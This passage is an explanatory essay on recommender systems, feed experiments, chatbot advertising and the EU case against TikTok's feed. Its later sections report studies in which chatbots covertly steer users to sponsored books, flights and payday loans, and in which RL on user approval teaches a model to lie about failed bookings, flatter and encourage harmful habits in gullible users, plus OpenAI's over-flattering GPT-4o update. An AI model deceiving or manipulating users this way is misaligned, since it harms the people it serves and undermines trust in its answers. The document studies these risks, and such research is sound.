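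Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrity content, which should have made users more willing to watch celebrity videos and similar ones when the feed offered them. Users watched a larger share of what they were offered, but the increase was spread over almost all categories and had no significant relation to celebrity content. This counts against an advertising effect specific to celebrity content, though Luo and colleagues accept that the clips might still have made people fonder of the platform in general.

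Two results give reason to doubt the full explanation. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games videos. In the paper's data, the recommender adjusted most for users who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos, as the model predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

A change in sleeping habits could produce some of the same results. People who stayed up late for a week may have kept doing so. If late-night viewers see more videos about games and fewer about cars year-round, more late-night viewing would change the daily mix of videos even if the recommender had learned nothing about anyone.

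The comparison also rules out learning from all users together as the cause. Luo and colleagues point out that such learning affects both groups, which makes the measured difference smaller. The difference must come from each user's own record, to which the boost added at most one video. Perhaps the first response led to a slightly different feed, which led to further responses, and so on. The platform could test this by excluding the campaign week's records from training for a random half of the boosted users. If their late-night use stayed as high as the other half's, the recommender's learning was not the cause.

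Whichever explanation is right, nobody rewarded the system for keeping these people awake, and the platform's campaign was meant to do the opposite. A similar loop could arise in Kuaishou's ad system, where a change in users enters the training data and the system responds to it without having planned the change. The platform also earns money from ads in the feed, so it probably profited from the campaign's failure.

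### Changing people's political feeds

Most randomised experiments on feeds have looked at politics. Unlike the bots in the YouTube audits, their participants have opinions that can change.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The test lasted three months (Clementson, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, 2026). Another experiment, also three months long, cut what more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026)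 reports that this had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in the media or polarisation, even among those who had seen the most misinformation beforehand.

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

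Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the parties.

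*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that left X's algorithm running but rearranged the feed it produced. A browser extension used a language model to check each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

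Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to about three years of change in American society. Both confidence intervals come very close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but the results from the two halves of the experiment were consistent with each other.

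| Change to the feed | Length | Effects detected | No effect detected on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm off | 3 months | Content seen, engagement | Polarisation, political attitudes |
| Facebook and Instagram: 70% less from untrustworthy sources | 3 months | None on attitudes | False beliefs, trust in media, polarisation |
| X: algorithm on | 7 weeks | Views on current issues, accounts followed, engagement | Party support, feelings about parties |
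| X: algorithm off | 7 weeks | None on attitudes | Views on current issues, party support, feelings about parties |
| X: 91% fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Warmer toward the other party, less anger and sadness while scrolling | Engagement |
| X: 23% more hostile posts | 1 week | Colder toward the other party, more anger and sadness while scrolling | Engagement |

### Why the results differ

The shortest experiment changed how people felt about the other party and the longest ones did not, so length cannot be the main reason for the difference. What each experiment changed in the feed probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all posts of one kind, chosen because they seemed likely to cause hostility. Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, most of them slightly. On X, for example, conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15%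 of the chronological one.

The timing of the survey may also have helped Piccardi and colleagues find an effect, since they questioned people the day after the experiment, during an election campaign. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. The change in feelings toward the other party may also fade.

The University of St.Gallen, where one researcher on the 2023 experiment on X works, suggests that opinions on current issues, such as an investigation, shift faster than political identities, such as party affiliation. Those identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

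The effect of an algorithm also seems to depend on which feed people start with. In the 2023 experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which show only accounts they follow, then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching an algorithm off does so little because people keep following the accounts it led them to. If they are right, the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram removed the algorithm too late, after it had already helped to build people's networks. This explanation is plausible, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways that the survey did not record, and they may be easier to influence.

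None of this shows that a recommender would gain by making people hostile. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarised users clicked more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, reposts or likes in either direction, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. But their experiment, with a few hundred people, was far too small to detect the differences that platforms care about, such as the 0.85% increase in viewing time from a change that YouTube adopted.

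The null results for political attitudes are also limited reassurance about advertising, since none of those experiments recorded what participants bought. An advertiser needs someone to buy a product once, which doesn't require a change of identity. The square-choosing game and the bedtime campaign measured what people chose and how long they stayed. These outcomes are closer to what advertisers pay for, and both changed.

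### What creators and advertisers make in response

All the feed experiments compare users who draw on the same supply of posts. Clementson argues that they therefore miss how ranking changes that supply. People who post learn what will spread from which messages ranking rewards, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. This effect could be large even if the short-term effects on individual users are small.

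Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of posts are sales pitches disguised as personal stories, and the ranking gives each of them 1.5 times as many views as other posts. They make up 14% of what people see in the ranked feed and 10% of what a comparison group sees in an unranked one. Creators notice which posts do well, and after a year 20% of posts are disguised pitches, which now make up 27% of the ranked feed and 20% of the unranked one. An experiment at this point would find a difference of 7 percentage points. But the share in the ranked feed is 17 points higher than it would have been if posts had never been ranked for anyone, and the share in the comparison group's feed has doubled.

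In 2023 data from X, posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one, while political activists' share was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. This presumably gives newspapers less reason to put effort into X and activists more reason to post. The experiment could measure how the ranking affected readers, but not how it affected the number of articles or posts people produced.

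Users can be steered this way even if the recommender does not plan ahead. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click will still bring an audience to a creator who has learned, over months, which stories put viewers in the mood to buy.

To measure such effects, a company has to randomise the people who produce content. Meta did this when it tested AdLlama on advertisers, who then created more versions of their ads. Comparing users would not have revealed this increase. Testing a ranking rule is harder because creators respond to their whole audience. A company could apply the new rule to everyone in some randomly chosen regions and keep the old one elsewhere. That would work only where creators make content mainly for local viewers, and there might be too few such regions for a precise estimate.

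## Chatbots that recommend and carry advertisements

In a feed, a recommender chooses among items that other people have made, and advertisements appear between them as separate items. A chatbot built on a large language model writes its recommendations itself. If a user wants help choosing a tent, the chatbot can suggest three, describe each and answer questions about them. If a company has paid to promote one of the tents, the chatbot can advertise it in the same sentences that describe and recommend it.

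Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a conversation reveals buying intent in more depth than a one-off search, because people write at length and refine what they want over several messages. Someone who searches a shop for "family tent" reveals little else, but after a few messages to a chatbot, the same person may have mentioned a budget, two small children and a tent that leaked last summer.

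When a chatbot is modeled as a Markov decision process, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply, so the chatbot can write a new action for each person instead of picking one from a catalogue. A chatbot rewarded for sales would control what people see and also get credit for what they buy. A system needs both to learn to steer people toward ads. OpenAI says it has built ChatGPT to keep control over what people see separate from credit for what they buy.

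### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began showing ads to free users in the United States on 9 February 2026, and more than 600 advertisers had joined by late March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which also reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT shows no ads to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers or to accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s.

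EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system picks an ad:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, and looks up ads that might match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
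4. An auction decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. Advertisers can also supply "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant. If the user has left ad personalisation on, the system also draws on other parts of their ChatGPT use.

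OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the ad auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the usual auction of this kind, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the score is the predicted click rate. If a tent maker bids $5 a click and 1% of viewers would click, each showing is worth 5 cents. If a campsite bids $3 and 2% would click, each showing is worth 6 cents. The campsite wins and pays $2.50 a click, because $2.50 × 2% is 5 cents. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

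Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and can ask the system to aim for conversions. In one type of campaign, they pay by the click, but the system tries to find people who will go on to buy. It can do this because advertisers report purchases to OpenAI, either through code on their web pages (the Pixel) or directly from their own computers (the Conversions API). By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding for clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

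OpenAI therefore has the data an RL agent would need to learn which ads lead to sales in which conversations. It is unclear whether the company uses RL for this. EconoTimes describes the nominating model as "post-trained", a term that covers both RL and training by imitation.

Some of the company's partners now run geographic experiments, which compare sales in places with and without the ads to measure how many purchases the ads caused. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a statistically significant gain for one wellness brand, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. It also reports that 93% of a leather company's visitors from ChatGPT ads were new, which is much weaker evidence because some of them might have found the company anyway. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) is less favorable.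 It describes ads that drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but says "the problem came after the click". AdLlama's test left the same gap between clicks and purchases.

### Whether advertising can reach the answers

In August, OpenAI wrote, "Advertising does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides." The design partly supports this claim. According to EconoTimes, ChatGPT uses separate services, models and code for advertising and for generating replies, so an advertiser's bid cannot directly affect the text of an answer.

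The chatbot's answers influence the ads by design, because the ad system reads the conversation. A reply that ends by asking about the user's budget is helpful, and it also makes the next ad easier to match and more valuable. If OpenAI tested two versions of the answering model and kept the one that brought in more money, the version that asked more such questions might win, even though neither had access to the ads. eBay put its short-sighted ranking system into production after a similar test.

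Nothing suggests that OpenAI chooses its models this way, and its promise seems to rule it out. But separate code cannot prove that OpenAI has kept that promise. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained or fine-tuned to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI could partly answer this by letting outside auditors confirm that advertising income does not influence how it trains the answering model or which version it releases.

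In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Trust is a better measure than the one used in DEAR, which recorded only whether people stayed, but measuring trust would still miss any influence that users did not notice.

OpenAI is also testing a format in which the separation matters less. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The agent answers the user's questions on the seller's behalf. Because the user has chosen to talk to it, this is more like walking into a shop than receiving biased advice, but how well a chatbot can sell becomes a practical question.

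### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", but most participants did not know this.

One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books in the top two places. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b). Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of them sponsored. One version of the chatbot displayed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three were instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and differed in how open they were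 about it.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Salvi and colleagues then told them about the sponsorship and let them choose again.

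| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, persuasion that the model hides | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

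Random choice would have produced 20%, and the search page barely beat that. The headline comparison, in which persuasion nearly tripled the rate for search, therefore uses a form of placement that hardly worked. Comparing the two unlabelled chats is more informative because they had the same layout and the same models. There, the instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points. Conversation alone made little difference, and the five models did not differ significantly.

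The instruction let the models choose their methods, and Salvi and colleagues analysed which ones they used. The models almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives but rarely did so for other books. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. Outright false claims were rare, though about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

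The models also presented unsponsored books less favorably, either by adding caveats and warnings much more often than they did for sponsored books or by describing them so flatly that there was little reason to want them. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation, and readers who were already wavering may have prompted more of them.

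When the models were also instructed to hide what they were doing, they used most of these tactics less and no longer influenced a fifth of all participants. In this version, 14.6% of people noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% in the openly persuasive one. Those who noticed usually knew which books the model was promoting.

### Whether people wanted the books

Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot genuinely convinced people, since those who had only been talked into a book would have given it up for cash.

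This is a reasonable point in the chatbot's favour, but the test is weak. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet roughly two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they had chosen, and weak preferences are easy to change. The sponsored book was also picked at random from five that matched the reader's request, so a reader who accepted it lost little. Steering people toward something worse or more expensive should be harder.

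After participants learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their books fell by 5 points, which is about one in seven of the third or so who had kept them until then. Some of these people had chosen unsponsored books, so the proportion who gave up their book among those who had kept a sponsored one may have been higher, up to nearly a quarter. The share who kept their books fell by 3.2 points even when the chatbot had described every book neutrally, which suggests that many people were reacting to the sponsorship itself and not to the sales talk.

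Salvi and colleagues steered existing models with written instructions alone and did not train any. Their experiment is therefore evidence about what such models can do when an operator tells them to sell, but not direct evidence about what RL would teach them. The experiment also did not test a commercial advertising product. ChatGPT's ads appear below a reply that, according to OpenAI, has no instruction to favour them. Finally, the experiment covered only one cheap type of product and a single session of about 11 minutes, whereas repeated use could make people more trusting or more wary.

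### What a "Sponsored" label leaves out

The labelled version disclosed as much as most disclosure rules would require. It warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and it marked those books throughout. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That does not show that labels have no effect. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1 point in the share of people choosing sponsored books. The labelled group also took part at least two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison was not strictly randomised. But even if labels reduced the share by 12.5 points, nearly half of people would still choose sponsored books, far more than the 27% who chose them when the chatbot described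 all books neutrally.

The placement of the label may be one reason. In a feed or below a ChatGPT answer, the label marks the whole advertisement, so a reader can discount or skip all of it. In the book experiment, it marked the sponsored title, but the lukewarm descriptions of the other four books had no label. A reader who discounted the praise for the sponsored book could still have believed those descriptions. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's advice. The models also occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

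Operators may also have a reason to prefer faint ad labels. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested an early chatbot that included personalised ads in its answers. According to a summary in Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Generated Ads*, people often failed to notice the ads unless the chatbot disclosed them, and disclosure lowered their trust. Adding the ads reduced the model's scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%, so ordinary tests of answer quality would not have revealed them either.

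A label that disclosed the actual influence would have to read something like "this assistant has instructions to favour book B, and wrote all five descriptions". Another option is to give the model that compares products no commercial goal. Salvi and colleagues list this among possible structural remedies, and OpenAI claims to do it for ChatGPT's answers.

### Dearer flights and payday loans

Readers lost little by taking a sponsored book, but Wu and colleagues asked chatbots to recommend flights in an experiment where the sponsored option cost far more. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten models whose weights are public and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The chatbot plays a travel assistant on a booking site that has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between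 a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another with a similar schedule at $500 to $700.

Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight. In the repeat experiment, the ten open models did so in 46.9% of trials on average, with a range from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53%. These figures depend heavily on which model classifies the replies. GPT-4o was the classifier, but when other models classified the same thousand replies from the open models, the rate was 65% or 71%. No people took part, so the experiment does not measure what people buy.

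The user's wealth affected recommendations much more than the size of the site's commission. In a separate test with a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users who had $500 and to 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. The model was told about the commission but had never been rewarded for earning it. Its recommendations seem to have depended on whether the user could afford the sponsored flight.

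In another test, models were instructed to promote three payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Promotions were counted with a keyword search, and a small manual check suggested that the search rarely counted a warning as a promotion.

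Maier and colleagues then tried adding a sentence to the user's message:

| The user's added request, in brief | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
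| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The best of these requests nearly eliminated the problem, according to all three markers. It worked better than anything Maier and colleagues tried on the operator's side, where instructing GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight always cost about twice as much. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The test shows that these models will follow a clear rule from the user even when the operator has asked for something else. This helps people buying flights, but a reader looking for a novel has no such rule to give, and a chatbot can slant a comparison of books through what it writes in the table. Users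 also have to know that they need the remedy, and Maier and colleagues accept that it would do little for someone in financial distress who turns to a chatbot for help.

### Training a model on users' approval

A written instruction to sell gets a model to use what it has already learned about selling. RL with clicks or purchases as the reward could also teach it pitches that nobody had thought of. If the reward included the commission, the model's indifference to commission would probably not last, because a 20% commission would count twenty times as much as a 1% one on the same fare.

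Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a related case, in which the reward was the user's approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Simulated users, played by other language models, talked to it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely, and the new model then talked to more simulated users. The conversations covered four kinds of situation and started from about 128,000 different openings.

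- Users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and were happier later in the conversation if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
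- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone and its safety training discouraged deception.

Most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

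Even a group this small is enough because the model can reserve harmful replies for its members. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 1 with a gameable user and lowers it by 1 with anyone else. Using it with everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96, but using it only with the gameable 2% would raise the average by 0.02. That gain is tiny, but no loss offsets it, so with enough data training will tend to find it. A seller's reward has the same structure, so a model can benefit from learning a pitch that repels most customers if it can tell from the conversation who will fall for it.

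Most of the steering in the simulated recommenders depended on a long horizon, but here the horizon was one or two replies. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour did not get noticeably worse. Shortening the horizon is the simplest remedy for user tampering, but it would therefore do little against a chatbot that can give a harmful reply and be rewarded for it in the same exchange.

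Other remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead gently discouraged users from travelling, which is harder to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were gameable.

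The main weakness is the simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-ups are unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a few real users respond in this way. The models were also small. The team tested Llama and versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters, and got similar results. The experiment contained no advertisements, so extending its findings from user ratings to purchases is an inference, though a small one.

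Real users have since encountered a milder problem than encouragement to use drugs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update also included other changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unclear. Still, a reward of this kind reached a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and the company's tests before release did not stop it.

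### What a trained seller might learn to hide

The book experiment and AdLlama each provide some of the evidence from real people that Williams's simulation lacks. The book experiment showed that people choose differently when a chatbot sells to them, and AdLlama showed that RL on a model of real people's clicks improved the wording of ads. Neither involved training a chatbot on what its own customers bought.

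The book experiment suggests what such training would favour. For every 100 people, hiding the persuasion led to 20.5 fewer sponsored choices and kept 7.7 people from noticing it. A seller rewarded only for today's sales would therefore persuade openly. Hiding would be worthwhile only if the seller lost more than about 2.7 sales for each customer who noticed, for example because the customer didn't come back. That is unlikely within a single session but might well happen over a year of shopping.

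Ads blindness made a longer horizon mostly good for users of Google's search pages. The same long horizon could reward a chatbot for selling subtly. Only customers who notice the selling leave, and the company can keep them either by selling less or by selling less visibly. Sales and return visits would look the same in both cases.

Salvi and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the instructions that operators give their chatbots. This would catch all the bias in the book and flight experiments, where it was written into the instructions in plain English. But a preference that a model learned from its reward would not appear there. To find it, an auditor would need to know what the company rewarded during training and test the model on the kinds of people it had learned to tell apart. Williams's model gave good advice to 98% of its users, so an auditor who posed as a typical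 customer would probably have missed the problem.

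## The European case against TikTok's feed

Outside auditors can seldom find out what a company rewarded during training, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand internal documents and data from the largest platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives it this power and places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2026 the Commission used the Act to challenge how TikTok's feed responds to its users. The case concerns harm to users' well-being, not steering toward advertisements. But TikTok can show more ads to people who watch for longer, and one of the Commission's remedies could change what the feed optimises.

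### Three sets of findings

The first findings, on 6 February, concerned addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission also says that users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that the parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

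On 24 July the Commission objected that children aged 13 to 15 can easily make their TikTok accounts public, and that anyone on the internet can see the private accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). These findings concern account settings and have little to do with ranking. TikTok said it would review them.

The findings of 6 November concern the "rabbit hole effect" of For You, TikTok's main feed. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

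As of mid-November 2026, all three sets of findings were preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and earlier DSA disputes have lasted a year or more. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue.

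A fine of that size might still cost a company less than a redesign. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of a company's income and a less absorbing feed would cut European income by 10%. The redesign would then cost 2% of worldwide income a year, matching the maximum fine after three years. The DSA therefore also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

### How viewing leads to more of the same

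The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. In press release details quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission alleges that the system treats repeated watching and liking as signs of interest, even when the videos are about weight loss or body image. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice to see less of something.

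*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports the Commission's complaint that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. An invented example shows how this could happen. A ranker scores each video by the number of seconds the user will probably watch, and predicts 40 seconds for a weight-loss video and 15 for a cooking video. If pressing the button subtracts 10 from the score of weight-loss videos, they still lead by 30 to 15. If it subtracts 30, cooking moves ahead by 15 to 10, but weight loss leads again, by 25 to 15, once the penalty has faded by half.

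A myopic ranker would behave this way too, so the findings are not evidence that TikTok's feed uses RL or has learned to change anyone's preferences. A long-horizon agent would be further rewarded for showing such videos if they led to longer sessions.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, and to disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending content. TikTok could interpret the second change narrowly and stop giving its models records of past viewing, but still rank videos by how long people will probably watch. The predictions would get worse, but the feed would still be optimized for viewing time. Removing viewing time from the ranking score, or from the reward if there is an RL agent, would change what the feed is optimized for. Even then, TikTok could still select for viewing time by running A/B tests and keeping whichever version of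 the feed people watched longest.

### What the Commission has to prove

According to Martin, Commission officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They studied some 20,000 videos with help from mental health specialists and people who know how such systems are designed. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day", because they believe the harm comes from repetition. One official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. The investigators are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

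TikTok has the right to challenge this evidence, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to judge it. Like the YouTube audits, tests of a feed can't show how the videos affected people. Stokel-Walker quotes the social media researcher Carolina Are, who says courts and policymakers want to test whether "addictive" is the right word.

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services diligently, including risks from the design of their recommenders. Article 35 requires them to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. The Commission alleges that TikTok did neither adequately. It can establish this without proving that the feed made anyone ill, which would be harder, so a final decision against TikTok would be only weak evidence of how much harm the feed does.

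TikTok's own risk report from 2025 supports part of the Commission's case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the report treats "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok accepts that such viewing may harm well-being even when every video follows its rules. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to avoid series of similar videos, and it rates the remaining risk as medium. To support this rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so these figures can't show whether dispersion works.

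Isola would instead measure how often, and for how long, the feed shows people harmful series of videos. Those two measures can give different impressions. Suppose each video in a user's feed has an independent 80% chance of being about weight loss. The chance that five in a row are about weight loss is then 33%. If dispersion lowers the 80% to 60%, the chance of such a run drops to 8%, but the user still gets, on average, 60 weight-loss videos in every hundred. TikTok could cite the drop in runs, and the Commission could still object to how many weight-loss videos the user sees.

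TikTok may already have better evidence. Martin, citing a Bloomberg report, describes an internal review showing that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of its users from receiving changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single case can't show whether the changes would have helped him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how much the changes reduced repetition and whether they also reduced viewing time.

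### Which duties reach the reward

The DSA has several other rules on recommenders and advertising. In terms of a Markov decision process, most of them restrict the state (what the system knows about the user) or require platforms to tell users something about the system, but they do not restrict the reward.

| DSA rule | What the platform must do | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters in its terms, and any options for changing them | What users know |
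| Article 38 (largest services only) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | The state, for users who choose that version |
| Article 26(3) | Not target ads by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | The data used to choose ads |
| Article 28(2) | Not target ads by profiling at users it knows with reasonable certainty to be minors | The data used to choose ads |
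| Articles 34 and 35 (largest services only) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Potentially anything, including the reward |

A feed without profiling could show everyone the most popular videos in their country and still be designed to maximize viewing time, though it would be worse at keeping any one person watching.

The limits on targeted ads also leave a gap when the feed itself is personalised. Suppose a 15-year-old lingers on skincare videos and the feed shows more of them. An advertiser can then pay to appear beside skincare videos without using any data about the viewer. The ad arguably involves no profiling, even though the viewer saw it because the feed profiled them. A recommender rewarded for advertising income could learn to choose each video partly for the ad that could go next to it.

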